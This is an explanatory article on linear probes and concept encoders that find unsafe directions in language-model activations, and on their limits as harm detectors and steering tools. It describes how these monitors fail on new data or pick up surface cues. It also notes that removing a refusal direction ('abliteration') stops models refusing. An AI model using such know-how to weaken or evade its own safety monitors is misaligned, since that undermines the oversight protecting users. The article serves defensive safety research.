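# Linear probes and concept encoders for finding unsafe directions in language model activations, and their limits

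## What is an unsafe direction, and how is one found?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and revises those numbers layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Researchers call these lists activations. Activations often contain information about whether the text asks for something harmful. An unsafe direction is a fixed direction in the space of activations along which harmful texts tend to score high and harmless ones low. Researchers use such directions to flag dangerous requests and to push the model away from a harmful answer while it writes.

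Much of the appeal of testing a model's activations is that it takes very little extra computation, because the model has already computed them. A common alternative is to have a second language model check every request, but *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) points out that this adds a large minimum amount of computation to each query, even though most queries are benign.

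### From a text to one vector

Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. Each list is called an activation, written h. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so researchers describe activations in terms of distances, angles and sides of a boundary.

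A request of twenty tokens has twenty activations at every layer, but the label "harmful" applies to the whole request, so researchers have to reduce the twenty vectors to one. A common choice is to keep only the last token's activation. In these models, a token's activation can draw on the tokens before it but not after it, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole text. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses this approach in its Safety Polytope method (SaP). Oldfield and colleagues instead average the activations of all the tokens. A third option is to take the largest value that any token reaches in each of the 4,096 coordinates.

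A model's "harm direction" always depends on the layer and on how activations are pooled across tokens. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for a harm direction in four chat models, once with last-token activations and once with the coordinate-wise maximum over tokens. At the same layer, the two resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to activations pooled the other way.

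### Directions, hyperplanes and linear probes

A direction is a vector w with as many entries as the activation h. The activation's score along that direction is the dot product w·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Adding a constant b gives a linear probe, a classifier that labels a text unsafe when w·h + b is above zero. The points where w·h + b equals zero form a hyperplane, which is a straight line in two dimensions, a flat plane in three, and the flat equivalent in 4,096. The region on either side of a hyperplane is called a half-space.

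The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers. They trained the probes separately from the network, so measuring the network did not change it.

There are two usual ways to find the direction w. The simpler is the difference of means, which is the average activation on the unsafe examples minus the average on the safe examples.

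w = (mean of unsafe activations) − (mean of safe activations)

A natural choice for b puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. This method requires no training in the ordinary sense and can work with little data. Llorente-Saguer used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

Logistic regression is the other way to find a direction. It passes the score s = w·h + b through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and treats the result as the probability that the text is unsafe. Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probability of the examples' labels. As Alain and Bengio note, the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

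### A worked example

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and take three safe and three unsafe texts.

| Activation | True label | Difference-of-means score, 3x − y − 8 | Maximum-margin score, 5x − 4y − 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | safe | −9 | −14 |
| (1, 3) | safe | −8 | −17 |
| (5, 5) | safe | **+2** | −5 |
| (3, 0) | unsafe | +1 | +5 |
| (5, 1) | unsafe | +6 | +11 |
| (7, 5) | unsafe | +8 | +5 |

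The safe points average to (2, 3) and the unsafe points to (5, 2), so the difference of means is w = (3, −1). The midpoint of the averages is (3.5, 2.5), where w·h = 10.5 − 2.5 = 8, so the threshold is 8 and b = −8. The probe classifies five points correctly, but it misclassifies the safe point (5, 5) as unsafe, with a score of +2. That point might represent a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

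Another straight line classifies all six points correctly, so this error does not come from using a flat boundary. When such a line exists, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights converges towards the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Here that line is 5x − 4y = 10, and its direction, (5, −4), is about 20 degrees from (3, −1).

Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression can miss the better direction even when it sorts the texts well. In the example, both classes are spread along a shared diagonal, from lower left to upper right, as they would be if some other property of the texts, such as length, varied within each class. Logistic regression tilts its boundary to cancel that spread. This helps to sort the points, but the resulting direction, (5, −4), no longer leads from the typical safe text to the typical unsafe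 one. The difference-of-means direction, (3, −1), does so exactly. In experiments with true and false statements on Llama 2 models, Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes generalized about as well as other probes, and that their directions had more effect on the model's output.

They also describe a compromise for classifying new data of the same kind as the training data, which corrects the difference of means, w, for the spread within each class. The corrected direction is Σ⁻¹w, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. For the six points, the correction turns (3, −1) into a multiple of (43, −41), and a threshold halfway between the class averages then classifies all six correctly.

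### Why expect a direction at all?

Nothing guarantees that harmfulness corresponds to a direction. The expectation comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Its best-known ancestor is a 2013 result by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". The hypothesis spread in its current form after Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that each feature of the input has its own direction and that an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each multiplied by its strength:

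h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

One argument that networks represent concepts as directions is that the next layer can then detect them easily. A layer is mostly a linear function followed by a simple nonlinearity, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction. Other formats would take more steps.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Their complaint that much of this literature uses it as a slogan is fair. The strong version of the hypothesis, that *all* features are directions, looks false, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak version, that *some* features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a counterexample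 isn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a single model, layer, feature and dataset. By that standard, researchers need to test whether harmfulness is linear in a new model rather than assume it.

### Several concepts on one neuron or direction

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer whose design makes the individual coordinates special, usually because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. The traditional objection to looking for a single "harm neuron" instead of a direction is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

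Elhage and colleagues explained this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In one of their small networks, five features shared two dimensions and their directions formed a pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when only one feature is present, at strength 1, the score along a neighbouring direction is also about 0.31. The network can tolerate this leakage if features are rarely present together, and a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) can filter some of it out. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces have room for many more features.

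The same arithmetic applies to a direction found from data. A text about siege warfare or toxicology might get a small "harm" score on an unsafe direction only because those concepts are not quite perpendicular to it. Chen and colleagues cite polysemanticity as their reason for giving SaP a concept encoder, a learned layer that turns h into sparser features before any safety test.

Researchers have recently disputed how serious the problem is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic examples. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and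 what neurons add to the model's computation. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

Superposition may also be the wrong explanation for some of the mixing that does exist. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Directions that are not perpendicular still leak into each other as a matter of geometry, but it is less certain than it seemed in 2022 that a model's own neurons are too polysemantic to use.

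### Detecting and steering

The boundary can be used for detection or steering. A detector checks which side of the boundary an activation is on, and blocks the request or alerts someone if it is on the unsafe side. Steering changes the activation while the model writes, to change the answer.

In the worked example, the unsafe point (7, 5) has a difference-of-means score of +8. The smallest change that brings the score to zero is to subtract 0.8 times (3, −1), which moves the point to (4.6, 5.8), on the boundary. In practice, activation addition adds a fixed multiple of a direction to h, while directional ablation removes whatever part of h lies along the direction. SaP uses one learned boundary both to check whether the activation is inside the safe region and to move it back if it is not.

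A direction that works well for detecting harmful text may not work well for steering the model, and vice versa. Detection only requires the score to rise and fall with harmfulness, for whatever reason, while steering requires the rest of the network to use that direction when it produces text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did, but steered the model about as well as trained methods.

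### How researchers keep score

The simplest measure of detection is accuracy, the share of texts the probe classifies correctly. The difference-of-means probe above gets five out of six right, an accuracy of 83%. Accuracy depends on the threshold and on how many safe and unsafe texts the test contains.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe separates unsafe texts from safe ones without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The six points form nine pairs of one unsafe and one safe point. The probe ranks eight pairs correctly and gets one wrong, because the unsafe point at +1 falls below the safe point at +2. Its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

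AUROC can make a detector look better than it would be in real use, where nearly all requests are harmless and even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Llorente-Saguer therefore also reports the share of harmful prompts caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones. Across 12 small models, the best linear directions averaged an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at that setting. Among a million requests, a thousand of them harmful, such a detector would catch about 800 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. AUROC can also stay high when the share caught is low. When Llorente-Saguer applied a direction from the base version of Gemma 3 to the chat version, AUROC was still 0.922, but the share caught was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction.

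Steering needs a different measure because it has to be judged by the text the model produces. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer, usually as judged by another model. It depends heavily on the attacks and on the model under attack. *BARRIERSTEER* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured an average ASR across nine attack methods of 6% for an unprotected Llama 2 7B and 51% for an unprotected Ministral 8B. A model that produced only gibberish would have an ASR of zero, so ASR means little without a test of ordinary ability. In the same experiments, directional ablation lowered the ASR of Gemma 2 9B from 19.5% to 13.6%, but the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 50%.

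### Where the contrast with nonlinear constraints comes from

Tran and colleagues' BarrierSteer learns curved safety boundaries with small neural networks and uses them to correct activations as the model generates text. In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, they contrast these nonlinear constraints with earlier approaches that rely on "linear approximations or concept encoders", and cite SaP. They list linearity among SaP's limitations, arguing that flat boundaries cannot represent complex safe regions.

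The phrase "unsafe direction" is used for two methods whose boundaries have different shapes. A linear probe has a flat boundary in the space of activations. SaP's boundaries are flat in the space of features that its concept encoder produces, but they can bend in the original activation space because the encoder contains a ReLU.

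## What does a linear probe assume, and what does its accuracy prove?

A linear probe can sort safe texts from unsafe ones only if the activations, labels and training texts meet certain conditions. Steering with the probe's direction adds one more condition.

### What has to be true

A linear probe assumes that one hyperplane separates the activations of safe and unsafe texts at the chosen layer. This assumption fails when safe texts lie between two kinds of unsafe ones, and for some safety rules no hyperplane works. A probe can also fail because it is trained on the wrong layer. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, their probes misclassified 94% of images after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The best layer also depends on the data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained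 probes for harmful requests on eight overlapping parts of one dataset and picked the best layer for each part. For the model Qwen2.5-14B, the best layer ranged from 27 to 45.

A linear probe also assumes that each coordinate adds its weight times its value to the score, whatever the other coordinates are, so one feature can't change how another affects the score. The word "stop" makes a request about a seizure safer and a request about a rescue more dangerous, and one fixed weight can't represent both effects. A linear probe still works here if earlier layers have already combined the words into a feature such as "wants to hurt someone". If they haven't, the probe needs products of coordinates, which Oldfield and colleagues add in their polynomial classifiers. A linear probe uses none of the roughly 8.4 million pairwise products in an activation with 4,096 coordinates.

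The same constant b has to work for every topic. Suppose harmless questions about tax score −3 and harmful ones −1, while harmless questions about poisons score +1 and harmful ones +3. The probe ranks harmful questions above harmless ones within each topic, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful questions about tax also flags the harmless questions about poisons. Real datasets can also need different thresholds. One that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one of Tsatsos's datasets caught only 19% to 34% in another.

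Labeling a whole text also assumes that the label holds for its tokens. When a probe uses the average activation, its score is the average of the token scores, so it can miss a short harmful passage in a long text. If 5 tokens out of 100 score +10 and the other 95 score −1, the average is −0.45 and the text passes as safe. Training on every token with the text's label marks even the word "the" as harmful when it appears in a harmful text. Using only the last token avoids both problems, but it works only if that token's activation contains the relevant information from earlier in the text.

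The two training sets must also differ in harm and little else. A difference of means contains every average difference between the sets, so if the harmful prompts are also shorter or ruder, or come from a different website, the direction points partly towards those properties. Logistic regression will use the same cues. XSTest, the dataset on which Tsatsos trained the probes, reduces this problem by using the same alarming words in both classes. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe.

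Steering with a probe's direction works only if the direction that detects harm also controls how the model responds to it. Fitting the probe doesn't test this, because it uses only activations and labels, not the model's later behaviour.

### Why a perfect training score proves little

With few training texts and many dimensions, a linear probe can classify every training text correctly whatever the labels are, so perfect training accuracy doesn't prove that a hyperplane separates the classes beyond those texts.

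In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways of dividing N points into two classes that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. In d dimensions the count is

2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is zero when k is larger than n. The points must be in general position, meaning that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent. A probe's constant b acts as one extra dimension.

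A proof by Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds the points one at a time. If a hyperplane that separates the existing points according to their labels can also pass through the new point, shifting the hyperplane slightly can put that point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise, it produces one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that produce two equals the number of separable labellings of the existing points in d−1 dimensions. Repeating this step gives the sum.

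The six points in the earlier worked example have two coordinates, and the constant makes d = 3. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 separable labellings out of 64. If someone had labelled those points by tossing a coin, a straight line would still have had a 50% chance of separating them.

With 1,500 texts in 4,096 dimensions, the sum includes every nonzero C(1499, k), so it equals 2^1499. Doubling it gives 2^1500, the number of all possible labellings, so every labelling is separable, including those from coin tosses. The share of labellings that are separable falls to one half when N = 2d, or 8,192 texts in 4,096 dimensions, because the sum then covers exactly half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients. The share drops abruptly around this point, from more than 99.9% at 7,900 texts to less than 0.1% at 8,500.

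Many safety probes are well below that point. Tsatsos trained on at most 450 prompts, with activations of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, so a probe could reach perfect training accuracy on any labels. Oldfield and colleagues, however, trained on 86,800 texts, too many for any hyperplane to fit random labels.

### Checks against memorization and shortcuts

In 2016, Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features could fit random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless, and they suggested reducing the number of features. They also found that passing images of handwritten digits through the layers of an untrained network cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A probe's accuracy therefore needs a baseline, because some of it can come from a random transformation of the input.

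The basic way to guard against memorization is to test the probe on held-out texts, which were not used in training. A random split can leave near-copies of the training prompts in the test set. Tsatsos instead held out whole types of prompt, each safe type together with its unsafe counterpart. Held-out texts from the same source as the training texts still share that source's quirks, so a probe that relies on those quirks can pass this test and fail on a new dataset.

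Many researchers also retrain the probe on shuffled labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) does this for 13 language models on a task with three classes. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332, which is chance, with the shuffled labels. The test is easy to pass because shuffling leaves no pattern to carry over to new texts, so almost any probe will score at chance on them. The control is useful for ruling out scores that come from unbalanced classes or the fitting procedure, but it shows little about how much the probe could memorize.

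In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also used a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on new sentences in this task only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks.

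| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have almost the same accuracy on real tags. But the large MLP can also memorize random tags for nearly the whole vocabulary, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

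Accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task's random tags dropped substantially when the probes ran on a randomly initialized model.

Another check compares the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. If harmful prompts use different vocabulary from harmless ones, the probe may just be detecting keywords. On XSTest, Tsatsos's best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. The activations clearly helped on that dataset, though the margin can shrink on other data. Of all these checks, this one seems the most useful for a safety probe, because keyword detection is the shortcut most likely to work on harmful-request datasets.

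### Should a probe be simple?

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued instead for always using the most accurate probe available, even if it is complex. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Apart from sampling error, any probe gives a lower bound on that amount, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore reject the distinction between activations that encode a property and a probe that has merely learned the task.

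Their argument implies, as they point out, that if harmfulness can be worked out from a text, finding that information in the activations is no discovery. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the label than the text does. The model can only make that information easier to access. Alain and Bengio had made the same point by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person see that they need to run.

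Which advice to follow depends on the probe's purpose. For flagging dangerous requests, the best detector is the one that is most accurate on new data, whether the model already represents the distinction or the probe computes it. But a large MLP's accuracy is poor evidence that a model represents harm as a direction.

Current guidance is mostly cautious. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends simple probes where possible and baselines from random representations. It also describes minimum description length, a compromise from 2020 that scores a probe on both accuracy and complexity. The survey accepts probes for establishing that information is present, comparing layers and early triage, but rejects them as evidence that the model uses the information or as a basis for judging whether a model is safe. Low accuracy doesn't prove that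 a property is absent, since it may be present in a form the probe can't express.

Experiments support the objection that a probe can recover a property the model doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models trained on versions of a language task where a particular grammatical property was irrelevant. Probes still recovered the property, with up to about 80% accuracy.

### Detecting a property and controlling it

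A trained probe can tilt its direction to cancel variation unrelated to harm, as in the six-point example, so a direction that detects harm well can be a poor choice for steering the model. Suppose one coordinate of an activation records harm plus the length of the text, and another records length alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). This puts a large weight on the length coordinate, although that coordinate contains no information about harm, and steering along (1, −1) would also disturb the model's record of length. If length is unrelated to harm, the difference of means is (1, 0).

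*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that when a probe corrects for the spread within each class, multiplying its weights by the covariance of the activations gives the difference of means, up to scale. For the six points, the directions of the probe's weights and the difference of means are about 25 degrees apart.

The gap also appears in a large model, Llama 3.1 70B. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compares directions that distinguish math headings from code headings in the model's reasoning. A linear probe separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, against 0.945 for the difference of means. But when the researchers scaled both directions to the same length and used them to suppress tool use on 200 math problems, the difference of means suppressed it more. Average tool use was 0.235 with the difference of means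 and 1.235 with the probe's direction, and the model's accuracy was the same with both.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe on Gemma 2 2B told fake names from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet the model invented answers to about 70% of the fake questions. The researchers built one detecting direction from words that typically open a cautious answer, and a refusal direction from words that typically open a refusal, and found that the two were about 83 degrees apart. A second detecting direction, the difference of means, was nearly perpendicular to both, and adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often. Several very different directions detected fake names equally well, so there was no single "detection direction" to steer with.

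The separation was only partial, since pushing along the cautious-answer direction still cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. The angle between directions also doesn't predict whether steering will work. In the same model, one direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting, yet it was almost perpendicular to another direction that distinguished the two formats. Galeone and colleagues conclude that researchers have to try a direction out and can't rely on its angle to other directions instead.

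Other 2026 experiments found directions that detect a property but barely control the model's behavior. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe identified reasoning that carried an error forward, but steering along its direction had no more effect than steering along random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a true/false probe into features from a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations using a few active features. The features most aligned with the probe were often not the ones that affected the model's answers. These experiments show that detection alone is not evidence of control, but they concern truth, reasoning errors and tool use rather than harm. For refusal, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single difference-of-means direction separates harmful from harmless prompts and that removing it stops the model from refusing.

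### Does the model need the direction?

Successful steering shows that a push along a direction is enough to change behaviour, but a large push might do this even along a direction the model doesn't normally use. A necessity check tests whether the behaviour depends on the probe's direction, by applying directional ablation to that direction while the model runs and measuring whether the behaviour weakens. If a model refuses harmful requests just as often afterwards, the usual conclusion is that the probe found something the model doesn't rely on.

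*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an activation stores the same fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can recover y from the second coordinate. If the model, like the new probe, reads the second coordinate, its behaviour won't change even though it depends on y. If the model reads only the first, its behaviour breaks down even though y is still in the activation.

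Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After removing one probe direction, Jiang fitted a new probe, and in 58 of 60 cases its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. A better test keeps fitting probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beats chance or it reaches a set limit on the number of directions. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, so the information looked unused. Removing the whole set showed that the networks depended on it, because they lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Removing equally many random directions reduced it by under 4%.

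The result comes from small models and formal tasks, and in the larger pretrained models Jiang's procedure usually ran out of directions before probe accuracy fell to chance. The result also applies to directions found by training a probe, and removing a difference of means works differently. It makes the two class averages equal, and no hyperplane can fully separate two groups with the same average. In the (y, y) example, the difference of means is (1, 1), and removing that direction removes all information about y. Even then, a curved boundary might still separate the groups, and later layers might recompute the property from other tokens. Fitting a new probe to the altered activations, at the layer of the removal and at later ones, shows whether linearly readable information remains, and takes little compute compared with the ablation experiment.

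## How well do linear probes detect unsafe content, and what are they reading?

Linear probes usually score well on new texts from the same source as their training data. On texts from other sources, their performance ranges from nearly as good to almost complete failure. The most likely reason is that many probes learn the phrasing and vocabulary of their training prompts, either alongside harmfulness or instead of it.

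Many of the experimental results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe texts that the detector flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 72%. Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for finding unsafe texts and one for finding safe ones. F1 and macro-F1 depend on the threshold, unlike AUROC.

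### One direction for each subject and language

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) tested probes on the widest range of subjects and languages, in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. They trained probes on eight small language models, covering eight subject areas and 16 languages other than English. For each subject they used 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts, plus another 100 to choose the layer. With Llama 3.2 3B, usually the strongest of the eight models, logistic regression reached an F1 of 99% on finance prompts and 98% on legal ones. F1 was lower on social media prompts (80% to 83%) and on ToxiGen, a dataset of veiled hate speech (75%). Across the languages, F1 ranged from 75% in Arabic to 83.5% in German.

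In English, these probes beat every guard model in the comparison. Guard models are separate language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The best one scored 87.5% on finance. The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained each probe on 500 examples from the dataset they tested it on, but used the guard models as released.

Ermellino and colleagues fitted a new direction for every subject and every language, so the "single direction" in the title means one per setting. Their results show that one direction is often enough within a setting, but leave open whether finance and law, or Arabic and German, share one.

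They also report a causal test, but it can't show that the probe's direction affects what the model writes. They subtracted a multiple of that direction from the activations of unsafe prompts the probe had caught, then gave the altered activations back to the same probe without running the rest of the model on them. Nearly all flipped to "safe", while subtracting a random direction changed almost nothing. Both results follow from arithmetic. Subtracting α times the unit vector w/‖w‖ lowers the score w·h + b by exactly α‖w‖, so every prompt flips once α is large enough. A random direction does little because, in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to w.

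### Harmful intent across model families

Llorente-Saguer's probes on 12 small models are better evidence of generalization, because the tests included datasets not used in training. The probes were trained on harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They distinguished Alpaca prompts from harmful prompts in two unseen datasets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, with an average AUROC of about 0.96. AUROC was about 0.98 when the harmless prompts instead came from XSTest and contained alarming words.

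Some of the 12 models were "abliterated" versions, from which other people had removed the refusal direction. AUROC on these was within 0.003 of AUROC on the ordinary chat models, so the probes were not just detecting that a model was about to refuse.

In the same tests, at a 1% false alarm rate, the probes caught about 80% of harmful prompts. Among dedicated guard models, WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, caught 99.6%, Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion, caught 93.2%, and ShieldGemma, with 9 billion, caught only 30.4%. The advantage of a probe is that it adds only about 4 milliseconds to a model's normal processing. Its accuracy also depends on how the researcher collects the activations. When Llorente-Saguer put prompts in the models' own chat format and read the activations at the last token, the probes caught an average of 90.8% across the four chat models.

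### Agents that use tools

AI agents act by calling tools, such as a payment service, and an action can be unsafe even if no message in the record looks harmful. For example, a user might authorize an agent to review an invoice, but the agent might pay it.

In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained linear probes on complete records of agents' work from six benchmarks. They fed each record to a language model that hadn't produced it and probed that model's activations. On held-out records from the same six benchmarks, a probe on Qwen3-4B averaged a macro-F1 of 80.7%, compared with 62.3% for AgentDoG, the best of three guard models.

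In a second test, each benchmark was left out of training and then used to test the probes. The average score fell to 62.6% for probes on Qwen3-4B and 58.3% for probes on Llama 3.1 8B, against 61.1% for AgentDoG. Most of the 18-point lead had come from training on the same benchmarks as the test. On Qwen3-4B, the score for R-Judge fell from 95.0% to 85.4%, while the score for TraceSafe, a benchmark of risks in tool calls, fell from 77.5% to 41.7%. Combining information from several layers slightly raised the averages on unseen benchmarks, to 65.7% for Qwen3-4B and 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

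### High scores that don't come from a hyperplane

Some well-known "probe" results come from neural networks, which can learn curved decision boundaries. For example, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports F1 scores of 99.1%, 82.7% and 83.5% on three safety datasets, using the last token's activation from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The 99.1% score covers only the direct requests in the WildJailbreak dataset, not the disguised ones. The paper concludes that safety information in the model is "organized in linearly separable form".

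Their classifier is a six-layer network. They give its size as 12.6 million parameters, though the layer sizes they list imply about 13.9 million. A linear probe on the same 4,096 numbers needs only 4,097 parameters, one weight for each number plus the constant b. The scores show that a neural network can predict the label from the activations. A linear probe might do nearly as well, but they don't compare the two.

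A similar caution applies to SIREN, the detector that Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *LLM Safety From Within*. They first train a linear probe at every layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and keep the coordinates with the largest remaining weights. They then combine the selected coordinates from all layers, giving more weight to layers whose probes did well, and train a neural network on them to decide whether content is unsafe. On Qwen3-4B, SIREN averaged a macro-F1 of 86.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 83.4% for a guard model built from the same base model.

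Linear probes on single layers of Qwen3-4B peaked at about 79%, in the middle of the model. SIREN gains roughly eight points by both using more layers and replacing the linear classifier with a neural network. A linear classifier trained on the same combined coordinates would show how much each change contributed.

AI companies also have reason to want probes, since even a small cost matters when it applies to every request. Khatri and colleagues cite Constitutional Classifiers++, a system from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They report that it showed lightweight probes can match external classifiers at a fortieth of the cost. But their summary gives no false alarm rate and doesn't separate linear probes from other lightweight ones, so we can't tell from it how well linear probes work in production.

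### Reusing a probe when the model changes

Developers often replace a model with a new version trained from the same base, and retraining every probe takes time and labelled data. Tsatsos tested whether retraining is necessary, using probes from four base models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat model and to a "distilled" model, both trained from the probe's base model. The distilled model had learned from reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

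The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027, and most of the changes were gains.

A simple calculation helps explain why. Suppose the safe and unsafe activations form two equal round clouds. If the probe's direction is at an angle θ to the line between their centres, the distance between the centres along the probe's direction is cos θ times the full distance. At 35 degrees, cos θ is 0.82, so the separation falls by 18%. This would lower AUROC only from 0.93 to about 0.89, because AUROC changes slowly when the classes are already well separated. The probes on the distilled models did better than this, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, perhaps because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights and so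 did not change the score w·h + b.

The rotation had little to do with safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

In three of the four model families Llorente-Saguer studied, the harm direction rotated by 17 to 39 degrees between the base and chat versions, and reusing the base model's direction on the chat model lowered AUROC by at most 0.010. In the fourth, Gemma 3, the direction rotated by 73 degrees, and the base direction worked badly on the chat model. Harm was still linearly readable in that chat model, but along a different direction. Reusing a probe can work, but someone has to test it on each new model.

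### The case that probes read surface patterns

Every harmful prompt in AdvBench ends with a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompt does. Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier could separate the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99 by checking only the final punctuation, and therefore removed that punctuation before training. Datasets can also differ in many ways that are harder to spot.

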